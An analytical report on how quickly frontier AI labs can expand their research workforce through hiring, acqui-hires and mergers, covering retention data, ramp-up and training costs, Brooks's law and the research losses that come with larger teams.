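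Schons and colleagues looked for capable, trained researchers whom the labs had overlooked. They identified 403 consulting firms that offered machine-learning services and together had about 3.3 million employees. They judged LinkedIn profiles using keyword filters and language models, which they had first checked against 585 profiles rated by human reviewers. Their central estimate was that 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, had strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

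That is more people than the cautious estimate of Anthropic's entire research workforce. But the figure depends heavily on the statistical model that corrects for false positives. The CV-based method wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified people in the test sample, and applying that error rate directly to 3.3 million employees would produce some 240,000 false positives. The method also counted only nine researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, because it treated the firm like a consultancy.

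Schons and colleagues also tested companies on a three-day task, which was to extend a method for removing knowledge from a language model and test the result. They approached 97 companies, of which 20 applied and eight attempted the task. Three scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. All the trials took place within four weeks in July and August 2025, so a lab could find some competent help quickly. However, even the strong firms preferred an outside expert to set the research's goals and direction.

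AI tools might widen the pool further. If an agent can write the code and run the experiment, a mathematician with good ideas no longer needs years of practice in machine-learning engineering. But as these tools spread, Li and colleagues found, published output became more unequal among computer scientists active in both 2021 and 2025, even within groups who had once published at similar rates. Among those who had been in the top 5% for first-author papers, average output rose by about a third while the median stayed at two papers a year. The study did not measure who used AI, so it does not show whether the tools caused the gap, but it also does not support the hope that they mainly help people catch up.

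### Can a lab hire judgement in quantity?

In data from Li and colleagues, about 2,500 people, or 0.8% of active computer science authors, produced about 11% of the papers in 2025. This count splits credit for each paper equally among its authors, so someone with three co-authors gets a quarter. The 2,500 averaged 6.9 papers' worth of credit each, 14 times the overall average and 21 times the average for authors who had arrived since 2021. By this measure, a lab that failed to hire one of them would need about 21 newcomers to make up the output.

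Paper counts are a poor measure of what a frontier lab wants. They give a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough, which probably understates the differences between researchers. But some of the most productive authors run large groups and owe part of their output to their students, funding and computers, so a lab that hired one of them alone would not get all of that output.

The group of top producers also changes over time. Only 22% of its 2025 members had published at that rate in 2021. Another 68% had published less, and the remaining 10% had posted no computer science paper that year. People can evidently become much more productive, whether by learning, joining a better team or getting better tools. But these changes took up to four years, and a lab might have only one year in a fast takeoff.

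AI changes which skills labs are short of. When people wrote most of the code, a lab could ease the shortage by hiring good programmers from banks or consultancies. AI agents now do much of the coding, and the remaining work requires more of the judgement that the consultancies wanted someone else to supply. The pool of people who could help may therefore shrink as labs need them more, even though the number of trained people is rising.

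This argument could be wrong if good judgement is more common than it seems. Junior researchers rarely get to choose large experiments, so many may have good judgement they have never had a chance to show. A lab with plenty of experiment compute could let more of them try and keep those whose choices worked. This would take months, because an experiment's value often becomes clear only after others have built on it, and recruiters cannot test for this judgement in an interview. A lab that needs proven judgement sooner has to hire people with a record of good decisions on frontier models, most of whom work for its rivals.

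## Can a lab get researchers faster by buying companies or hiring whole teams?

A lab can try to hire people with a track record on frontier models away from their current employers. The quickest way is an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain another company's staff. In March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired almost everyone at one AI company. The announcement came a week after the date on its board's papers about the plan. But such deals have mostly been small, and acquired staff leave more often than ordinary recruits. The deals also move researchers between companies without adding any to the field.

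### How an acqui-hire works

The simplest method is to buy the company. The buyer pays the shareholders, the company becomes a subsidiary, and its employees come with it. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor this way, paying entirely in its own shares, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

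In several of the best-known deals, the larger company licensed a startup's technology and hired the people it wanted instead of buying the startup. Microsoft did this with Inflection, a chatbot developer that had about 70 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), set out the terms in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

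Microsoft first made job offers to individual Inflection employees. No offer depended on anyone else accepting, so Microsoft could not be sure how many would accept. It then bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which it said would let the new staff use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. Finally, it enlarged Inflection's line of credit and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for a transition period.

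The licence fee also compensates investors, who would otherwise be left with a company without its staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft's $650 million Inflection deal could be a ploy* puts the price at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Some investors were to get back 1.5 times their investment, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024).

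Buyers usually try to keep the staff by spreading their share awards over three or four years (Kim 2020, *Organizational Mismatch*). When Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, employees received cash for the shares they had already earned and would get more cash as they earned the rest, according to a report carried by techyes.

After a lab hires away a company's team, the company usually becomes less ambitious. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. Five months later, it said it would limit free use of its chatbot to reduce the load on its chips. Character.AI decided to focus on products and adapting existing models, with its former general counsel in charge, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Adept, a start-up that lost most of its staff to Amazon, gave up pursuing general intelligence to sell products to businesses,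 according to Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*.

### The main deals from 2024 to 2026

Companies rarely disclose when new staff start work, so the time in this table runs to the hiring announcement or the closing of the deal unless noted otherwise. The Character.AI price comes from PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*, and the share of Adept's staff comes from *Amazon Onboards Adept*. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) dates the first news of the Cursor deal to April.

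| Deal | Date | Reported price | People who moved | Time from first news | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Most of about 70 | None: announced once hired | CMA, Bloomberg |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not disclosed | About two-thirds of the staff | None: announced with the hires | *Amazon Onboards Adept* |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and 30 researchers, out of about 130 staff | Start date not reported | *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, PYMNTS |
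| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | The chief executive and a small group | About three weeks until he led Meta's new lab | Press reports |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and a small research team | None: announced with the hires | Press reports |
| SpaceX and Cursor | August 2026 | $60 billion in shares | The whole company | About four months | Nordqvist, Deccan Chronicle |

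The licence-and-hire deals were much faster than the Cursor purchase. SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor on 16 June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*) and completed the merger 59 days later. Character.AI, by contrast, was still interviewing candidates for senior management jobs the week before its founders left for Google.

None of the licence-and-hire deals brought in many people by the standards of a large lab. On the cautious estimate above, Anthropic has about 900 researchers. To double that number, it would need 13 deals the size of Inflection's, which would cost about $8 billion at the price Microsoft paid, or 28 the size of Character.AI's, which would cost about $76 billion at the price Google paid. Anthropic might be able to afford the $8 billion, but there may not be 13 such companies willing to sell. Google paid about $84 million for each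 person who moved from Character.AI, though that price also included a licence.

Several deals from 2026 involved companies that make tools for AI research and programming. Meta bought Conductor, an app that runs several coding agents at once, for its Superintelligence Labs (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes a proposed deal for a company that builds virtual environments for training AI agents. Teams like these might ease the human bottleneck by helping AI take over more of the work, but it is less clear that they would supply people who can decide which experiments matter.

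Chipmakers also compete for research teams. AMD completed its purchase of World Labs in November and made World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li chief scientist, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

### Hiring from rivals one person at a time

Meta, a very rich company, spent two or three months in 2025 recruiting individuals, and by late August it had reportedly hired about 50 people. At least two had gone back to OpenAI within weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Press reports described packages worth more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, and about $250 million for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. Meta executives disputed that such offers were common.

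Hiring 900 researchers at that rate would take nearly four years. Meta was looking for a small elite, so it could probably have hired faster with lower standards. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the same AI division, which suggests that it wanted more of only some kinds of AI staff.

Even an expensive hire may not stay. Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI founder whose return was a condition of Google's $2.7 billion deal, left for OpenAI 22 months later, in June 2026. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he had by then become a co-leader of Google's Gemini models. Two days after Shazeer left, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) says the labs place extraordinary value on "a tiny number of humans" who can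 direct automated research.

### Do acquired staff stay?

Kim tested this with US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers. The sample covered 3,700 high-tech start-ups bought between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared about 230,000 of their employees with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the same year. Kim matched workers on age, gender and previous earnings, and left out people in their first job.

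In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed later, and over three years acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave. These figures exclude people who never properly joined the buyer, about a tenth of the acquired staff. If they count as losses, the buyer lost about 40% of the start-up's employees within a year.

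Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, don't choose their new employer. To test this, Kim classed a deal as a mismatch if the acquired company's former employees had moved to start-ups more often than the buyer's had. Acquired workers left more often after mismatched deals, but a similar mismatch made almost no difference to whether ordinary hires left. Departures may therefore be less of a problem for Anthropic or OpenAI than for Microsoft, because people who like start-ups may find a young lab more familiar.

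Among acquired staff, the top quarter of earners were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year, possibly because they were waiting for their shares. *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) found a similar pattern in more than 30 million résumés. The gap in departure rates between acquired and ordinary hires was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, the people a frontier lab would most want.

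Kim's data don't separate people who resigned from those who were fired, or researchers from other staff. The main results also leave out founders and the earliest employees, and all the deals came before the current AI boom. Kim's explanation applies less strongly to licence-and-hire deals, because each person decides whether to accept an offer.

High turnover matters less if a lab only needs the team for a few months. Suppose a lab can buy a team of 100 that starts after one month, or recruit 100 individuals who arrive evenly over six months. If each group leaves at the first-year rate Kim found for it, the bought team provides about 465 person-months of work in the first six months, 58% more than the recruits' 294. Over the full year, the bought team provides about 929 person-months, only 8% more than the recruits' 858. These estimates don't account for training.

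### Does a ready-made team avoid the training?

Keeping a team together helps because its members already know who is good at what, and the buyer does not have to work out which of them deserves credit for past results. Kim cites research finding that the loss of one member caused a large, lasting decline in the output of the rest of a patenting team. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how that was "available to immediately transition" to Microsoft's own products, which it could not have got by hiring people separately.

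However, the CMA was deciding whether the deal counted as a merger, and did not measure how soon the team became productive. An employee of a start-up bought by a large technology company told Kim that the buyer's internal processes, language and rules "took months to learn". A team joining a frontier lab also has to learn its training code, how its models behave, its tests and its system for sharing chips. (The next section covers how long this takes for individual recruits.) Team members can help one another learn, but at first none of them knows how these things work.

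An acquired team can avoid much of this if it keeps its own code and works on something separate, such as a coding tool or a set of training tasks. Separation also seems to help with retention. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of Kim's study, found a smaller gap in turnover when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit, and when its founders stayed together. But a separate team does little to relieve a shortage of people working on the lab's main model. For that, the lab has to integrate the team, which takes more training and raises the risk that people will leave.

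### What slows a move

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a period after leaving a job. California does not enforce these clauses for ordinary employees, so a researcher in San Francisco can change labs within weeks. English courts enforce them if the terms are reasonable. In 2025, press reports described clauses of six months for some Google DeepMind staff in Britain and up to a year for some senior researchers. Some people spend this time on garden leave, when their old employer pays them to stay at home.

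FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects noncompete clauses and post-resignation leave of six to twelve months to slow hiring at new labs. A researcher who resigned at the start of a fast takeoff might do no research before it ended. If 100 researchers each spent six months on leave, the field would lose 50 person-years of work. A start-up that agrees to a deal can waive these restrictions, but a rival lab has little reason to. A lab can therefore get people faster from a willing start-up than from a competitor, even though the competitor's staff are more experienced.

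Merger review has so far been a smaller obstacle. A large US acquisition normally requires a filing and a waiting period before it can close. Senator Wyden's office complained in a letter that Amazon had avoided these requirements by hiring Adept's staff without buying the company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, was already investigating Microsoft's deal, according to Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024).

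Britain's CMA decided that hiring a team can count as a merger even without other assets. But in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), it opened its formal review in July, four months after Microsoft announced the hires, and cleared the deal in September. In a fast takeoff, a review this late might not affect the outcome.

Experienced researchers can also start their own labs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one such company was worth $5 billion by September. FutureSearch lists another, Discovery Loop, whose four founders all held senior positions at Google or Google DeepMind. Acqui-hires may lead more researchers to leave and start companies. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Toby Stuart suggests that acqui-hires give people the money and experience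 to do so.

### One lab's gain and the field's

In a field of 1,000 researchers, a lab with 100 could double its team by buying a start-up with another 100, but the field would still have 1,000. If ten of the newcomers then left research and the other 90 spent two months learning the lab's systems, the start-up's former staff would do 75 person-years of research in the first year instead of 100. The lab would still gain a great deal, but the field would lose 2.5% of its labour that year. To make up for this, the newcomers would have to be a third more productive at the lab than they were at the start-up.

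Researchers could get more done after a move if they had too little computing power before. The cost of training models had held Adept back, and its founders decided they could pursue their original goal better inside Amazon. The argument is weaker for Inflection, which had helped build what it called one of the world's largest computing clusters. Researchers could also get more done if the buyer had much better AI agents for them to direct.

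Moving people to the leading lab could matter even if the field as a whole gained no one. If only one lab is close to the threshold for a software intelligence explosion, its headcount may matter more than the worldwide total. But the lab would need the right people, and its rivals would try hard to keep theirs.

### Could whole labs merge?

A merger would bring in far more researchers than the deals above, along with the other company's chips. In Cotra's simple model, doubling labour alone would raise the pace of software discovery by about 40%, while doubling both labour and chips would double it, before any loss from coordination.

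A merger between two labs would benefit the field less than it would benefit the merged lab. Suppose each lab runs 100 experiments, and 30 of one lab's experiments repeat work that the other is doing in secret. Together they learn the results of 170 different experiments. If they merged and avoided all the repetition, they could run 200 different experiments, about 18% more. The merged lab would have twice as many results as either lab had alone. The merged lab might also try fewer unusual ideas, since one set of managers would choose all the experiments.

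Staff could move very quickly if they wanted to. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days, Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman soon returned, and the mass move never happened. Conditions for such a move were unusually good because Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology.

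Google's merger of DeepMind and Google Brain gives some idea of what happens after two research groups combine. Google announced the merger in April 2023, said in May that it was training a joint model called Gemini, and released the first version in December. The two groups already had the same owner and used the same kind of chips, so they avoided some of the work that separate companies would face.

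Two leading labs that tried to combine would also have more trouble with regulators than Microsoft did. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both strong ones. A full investigation can take six months or more, and the companies may have to stay separate until it ends.

A government could remove some of these obstacles by pooling the labs' staff in a national project. The US Defense Production Act allows companies to cooperate under government-approved agreements, with some protection from competition law. But the government could not easily force researchers to take part, and those who objected might resign. If the work were classified, many researchers would need security clearances, which can take months and are generally available only to US citizens. The project might then have to exclude some of the labs'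 best researchers or keep much of its work unclassified.

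## How long does it take before a new researcher adds to output?

A lab that decides to hire has to wait for the new researcher to arrive, and then for the ramp-up time, which runs from the researcher's first day until they are fully productive. Experienced colleagues also lose time to teaching them. With plausible figures for the hiring delay, ramp-up time and teaching time, a lab that expands its research workforce by half gains no extra output in the first six months and about a fifth more over the first year.

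### From an approved opening to a first day

A manager first gets approval for the post. Recruiters then look for candidates, many of whom have jobs and aren't looking for another. The lab's researchers interview the promising ones, usually several times, and the person they choose compares the offer with others before resigning. Two weeks' notice is customary in the US, while senior staff in Britain often have to give three months. A visa or a non-compete clause can add much more time.

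There is little public data on how long it takes to hire AI researchers. LinkedIn reported in 2021 that engineering and research jobs took about seven weeks from application to hire, longer than most other kinds of work. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* uses a version of Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's well-known simulation of software projects, with a hiring delay of 40 days, or eight weeks if those are working days. Adding two to four weeks of notice gives nine to twelve weeks, so three months is a fair assumption for an ordinary hire who needs no visa.

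A lab in a hurry could make offers to people it already knows and skip most of the interviews. It could not easily do this for hundreds of people, and interviewing them properly would take a lot of researchers' time. If the lab interviewed ten candidates for each hire and spent six researcher-hours on each candidate, hiring 500 people would take 30,000 hours, or nearly 190 months of one researcher's work, before any of them started.

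### Brooks's law

The best-known warning about adding people in a hurry comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he called this an outrageous oversimplification. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job without talking to one another, as in picking cotton. Programmers have to communicate, which takes more effort as a team grows (the next section covers this), and they have to do some tasks in sequence.

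Each new hire has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, and only people already on the project can teach most of this. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) points out that newcomers also introduce bugs while they are learning, which creates more work for the rest of the team, so their net output can be negative at first.

Brooks gives an example in which three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first month's work takes them two months. That leaves nine person-months of work and only two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on, and seven person-months remain when the fourth month begins. The team also has to redivide the work among five people, which wastes some of the work already done, and spend longer on testing.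 Brooks concludes that the project finishes as late as it would have with three people.

Training alone would not produce that result. Five trained people could do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, finishing the job after 4.4 months instead of the five that three people would have needed. The rest of the delay in the example comes from redividing the work and the extra testing.

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed*, thought that even this overstated the time lost to training, because three people could hardly have done enough in two months to need a whole month to explain it. McConnell also argued that the law applies only near the end of a project, and that managers often think the end is closer than it is. If a project that seems three weeks from completion is really six months away, new people have time to become useful. A critique in *Communications of the ACM* (2019)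 goes further and treats the law as a description of bad management.

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick concluded from a simulation that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later, a weaker version of Brooks's law. They based the simulation on interviews with project managers in five organisations. In the model, new employees do half as much work as experienced ones, who lose time training them. Managers stop hiring when they think their experienced staff cannot absorb any more people. Abdel-Hamid's *The dynamics of software project staffing* (1989) used the model to reproduce a real project and test how far adding people could substitute for extending the schedule. Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) reached the same conclusion as Abdel-Hamid and Madnick with their own simulation.

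Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* found that the rates at which people left, joined and settled in could raise a simulated project's cost and duration by as much as 40% to 60%.

There is little evidence from real projects. QSM, a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, looked at large projects in its database and found that those with large teams did not take notably longer than average. This is a weak test, because a project that starts with a large team does not have to train new people halfway through.

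Brooks's law is less relevant to a frontier lab because research has no single delivery date, and a lab can give newcomers their own experiments instead of adding them to a model that is nearly finished. But McConnell's objection about training is weaker at a lab, because a newcomer has to catch up on years of code and unpublished results rather than the two months of work in Brooks's example.

### How long ramp-up takes

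Zhou and Mockus measured ramp-up in *Developer Fluency* (2010) by counting the tasks that software developers completed each month as they spent longer on a project. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number stopped rising within a few months. In a large one, it rose for up to a year. But developers also took on harder tasks over time, and when Zhou and Mockus adjusted for difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they studied.

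Which of these results applies to a lab depends on what it needs people for. New hires who run routine experiments may add to output within a few months. But AI increasingly does that work, and the tasks left to people are more like the hard ones on which developers were still improving in their third year.

*Dynamics of Agile Software Development* simulates this kind of gradual learning by assuming that a team's productivity rises by 25% each time its average experience doubles. It also assumes that the average new hire arrives with the equivalent of 0.2 years of relevant experience, compared with a reference level of 1.5 years for the team. Under these assumptions, a team of only new hires would be about 52% as productive as an established one, which is close to the older model's rule that a newcomer does half as much as a veteran.

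Ramp-up could be shorter at a frontier lab than in these studies. Someone who moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic already knows how to train a large model and has to learn only how Anthropic does it. Labs also seem to be choosing people who need less teaching. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people than before because intuition had become more valuable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

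People from other fields probably take longer. OpenAI's six-month residency and Google's year-long one give a rough idea of how much time the labs thought necessary. Researchers who choose experiments also need to see how earlier choices turned out, which can take months however quickly they learn the code.

### A lab of 1,000 researchers adds 500

A worked example shows how these delays combine. It follows the reasoning in Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014), which treats training as an investment that pays off through the newcomer's later work. All the inputs are assumptions:

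- A lab has 1,000 fully productive researchers and decides to add 500.
- Recruiting takes three months, and all 500 start on the same day.
- Each newcomer's output rises evenly from nothing to that of an experienced researcher over six months.
- Each newcomer takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time for the first three months.
- Nobody leaves, and a larger group is no less efficient than a smaller one.

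On the day the newcomers start, the lab's output falls by an eighth, because teaching takes up the equivalent of 125 experienced researchers. If t is the number of months since then, output during the first three months equals the work of

875 + 500t/6

experienced researchers. It passes 1,000, its old level, after 1.5 months. By then the lab has lost about 94 researcher-months of work (one researcher-month is what an experienced person does in a month). It takes until the end of the third month to make up that loss.

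Since recruiting also took three months, the net gain six months after the decision is zero, although the lab has had 50% more researchers for half of that time. By twelve months, the newcomers have contributed 3,000 researcher-months and teaching them has taken 375, for a net gain of 2,625, or 22% of the 12,000 that the lab would have produced without them.

The next table shows the effect of different ramp-up times, assuming teaching always lasts half as long as the ramp-up. The middle columns count from the newcomers' first day, and the last two count from the decision to hire.

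| Ramp-up time | Output passes its old level | Loss made up | Net gain after 6 months | Net gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | −188 researcher-months (−3%) | 938 (8%) |
| 6 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | 0 | 2,625 (22%) |
| 3 months | 3 weeks | 1.5 months | 563 (9%) | 3,563 (30%) |
| 1 month | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1,188 (20%) | 4,188 (35%) |
| None | At once | No loss | 1,500 (25%) | 4,500 (38%) |

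Cutting recruiting from three months to one would help slightly more than halving the six-month ramp-up. With the ramp-up unchanged, the lab would gain 667 researcher-months after six months and 3,625 after twelve. No change to training can help within three months of the decision, because no new researchers have started yet.

The time it takes to break even does not depend on how many people the lab adds, as long as it has enough teachers. Adding 50 newcomers would lower output by far less than adding 500, but they would also add less later, so the lab would still make up its loss after three months. If only 200 of the 1,000 researchers knew enough to teach the important parts of the work, however, training 500 newcomers would take up more than 60% of those researchers' time. If the lab also depended on them to choose its experiments, it would slow down far more than in the example.

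The example is optimistic in two ways. It leaves out the time researchers spend on interviews. Including the 190 researcher-months estimated above would turn the zero gain after six months into a loss of about 3%. It also assumes that there will still be work for the newcomers when they become fully productive, nine months after the decision to hire. On METR's trend, the time horizon of AI models would have grown nearly sixfold by then.

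### Could AI assistants shorten the ramp-up?

Many of a newcomer's questions are routine, such as where a piece of code is, why a test fails or whether anyone has already tried an idea. An AI model that can search the lab's code and documents could answer many of these, which would shorten the ramp-up and take up less of experienced colleagues' time. Software tools to help newcomers are older than today's AI assistants. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024) reviews 32 studies of such tools published up to 2023, and notes that leaving new people to read code without help leads to long adjustment periods.

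In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews. Staff reported asking Claude, the company's AI model, questions they would once have asked a colleague, and some said this gave them fewer chances to mentor others. The study did not measure how long new people took to become productive.

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, tracked the performance of more than 5,000 customer-support staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. A similar effect at a frontier lab would cut a six-month ramp-up to about two months. But customer support consists of many short, similar tasks, and the assistant had learned from the best workers' past conversations. A lab has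 far fewer examples of good research decisions for an assistant to learn from.

AI can also help people produce work without learning much from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than those who let it write the code. The experiment was short, so it does not show how either group would have done after three months in a job.

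The amount a new researcher has to learn is growing too. Engineers at Anthropic each submitted five times as much code after six months, according to 华尔街见闻. The company's systems therefore change faster than before, and because AI wrote much of the new code, there may be no colleague who knows it well.

AI probably shortens the time new researchers spend learning tools and code, perhaps from months to weeks. There is much less reason to expect it to speed up learning which research is worth doing, the skill labs would most need to add if AI did the rest.

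### When half the staff are new

A lab that keeps growing quickly always has many people in training. Suppose that its headcount grows at a steady exponential rate g and nobody leaves. The people who have worked there for longer than some period s are exactly those who were there s ago. Their share of today's staff is

N(t − s) / N(t) = e^(−gs).

The median tenure is the value of s at which this share is one half. Solving e^(−gs) = 1/2 gives s = ln 2 / g, which is also the doubling time. For example, if a company has doubled in the past nine months, half of its people joined in that time.

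At Anthropic's average doubling time of 8.4 months, about half of the staff would have been there less than nine months. The investor Paul Kedrosky also estimated a median tenure of roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). His estimate is also based on the company's age and growth, so it is not independent confirmation. Departures would lower the median, because the company would also have to hire replacements. If 10% of staff left each year, regardless of tenure, the median would be about 7.6 months.

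These figures cover the whole company. If the research workforce grew only 1.6-fold a year, as in the cautious estimate above, the median researcher would have been at the company for nearly 18 months.

At the company's overall growth rate, about 22% of staff would be in their first three months, and 37% would have been there for more than a year. If each person in the first group needed a quarter of a colleague's time, and only those with more than a year's service did the teaching, it would take about 15% of the experienced staff's working time. That is manageable, but it would continue as long as new people kept arriving.

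The colleagues who would teach new researchers are already busy. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck for AI agents' work at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. An hour of teaching may therefore delay several agents' work as well as the teacher's. Newcomers could relieve some of this pressure fairly soon by checking routine output, if they knew enough to spot mistakes.

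Anthropic's AI progress has nevertheless sped up while the company was growing this fast. In the notes to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Labs that a large project can sustain workforce growth of 30% a year, and that faster growth strains the informal ways people work together. Anthropic has grown more than five times as fast. Vyssotsky was describing a single project and a company runs many, but Anthropic's record still counts against any fixed limit near 30%.

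It is weaker evidence that training takes little of existing employees' time. Anthropic's AI tools improved greatly over the same period and could have hidden a large loss of output to training. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new tools, but that comparison cannot show how much time those employees spent helping newcomers. Many of the new staff also worked in sales and other departments, so they needed little of the researchers' time.

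Steady growth also hides the output a lab loses while training newcomers, because their share of the staff stays the same. With the six-month ramp-up and the teaching load from the worked example, a lab that doubled every 8.4 months would get the work of about 73 experienced people from every 100 on its staff. That ratio would stay constant, so the lab's output would grow as fast as its headcount.

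A sudden increase in hiring would lower the ratio, which would settle at about 65 for a lab that kept doubling its research workforce every six months and about 42 for one that kept doubling every three. Probably between 11% and 22% of Anthropic's researchers are in their first three months, depending on how quickly the research workforce has grown. If the company doubled that workforce within three months, the share would rise to half. Anthropic has not had so high a share of new researchers since it was much smaller, if ever.

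## How much of the gain is lost as research teams get larger?

Even when everyone is fully trained, a lab with 1,500 researchers will probably not make progress one and a half times as fast as it did with 1,000. People in a larger group spend more time keeping one another informed and unknowingly duplicate more work. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many people are free to help. Nobody has measured these losses well. Most published figures imply that doubling the amount of research speeds up progress by 15% to 70%, and none comes from a frontier lab.

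### Keeping people informed

A group of n people contains

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 people and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If everyone had to talk to everyone else, each person would have 199 colleagues to keep up with instead of 99. Brooks used this formula to help explain why adding programmers can delay a project.

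No large organisation has every researcher talk to every other. Suppose 200 researchers form 20 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams. Each team has 45 pairs of people who talk to each other and the leaders form another 190, which makes 1,090 in total, about 5% of the 19,900 possible pairs. A lab with 400 researchers could have 40 such teams in four divisions, with leaders talking only within their division and the four division heads talking to one another. That makes 1,986 pairs, slightly less than twice as many for twice the staff.

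Managers can reduce communication further by dividing the work so that each team needs to know what the others deliver but not how they produce it. AI research is hard to divide this cleanly because all the improvements have to work together in one large model. For example, one team's new mix of training data may improve the current model but not the redesigned one that another team is testing. The teams also share the same chips.

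A lab that uses hierarchy to save time on communication may lose some of that time to repeated work, because leaders pass on only part of what they know. A researcher may, for example, spend a month on an idea that another team has already tried and dropped. AI tools that search old experiments could help, unless the lab restricts access to its results to protect its secrets.

### Repeated work

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different, because when two teams do the same work, the second copy of the algorithm is worth almost nothing.

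Economists describe this loss with the duplication parameter, λ. Tadepalli writes the standard equation for the rate of progress as

Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of AI technology and Ȧ is the rate at which it rises. R is research input before any deduction for duplicated effort, which λ accounts for. The constant δ converts research into progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Chan and colleagues mention both duplication and the fact that valuable work can be hard to split among more people, and in practice λ covers both problems.

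If a lab suddenly doubles R, nothing else in the equation has had time to change, so the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^λ. It doubles if λ is 1, rises 1.41-fold if λ is 0.5 and rises 1.23-fold if λ is 0.3. (R includes work done by AI, so doubling the number of people may not double R. A later section deals with this.)

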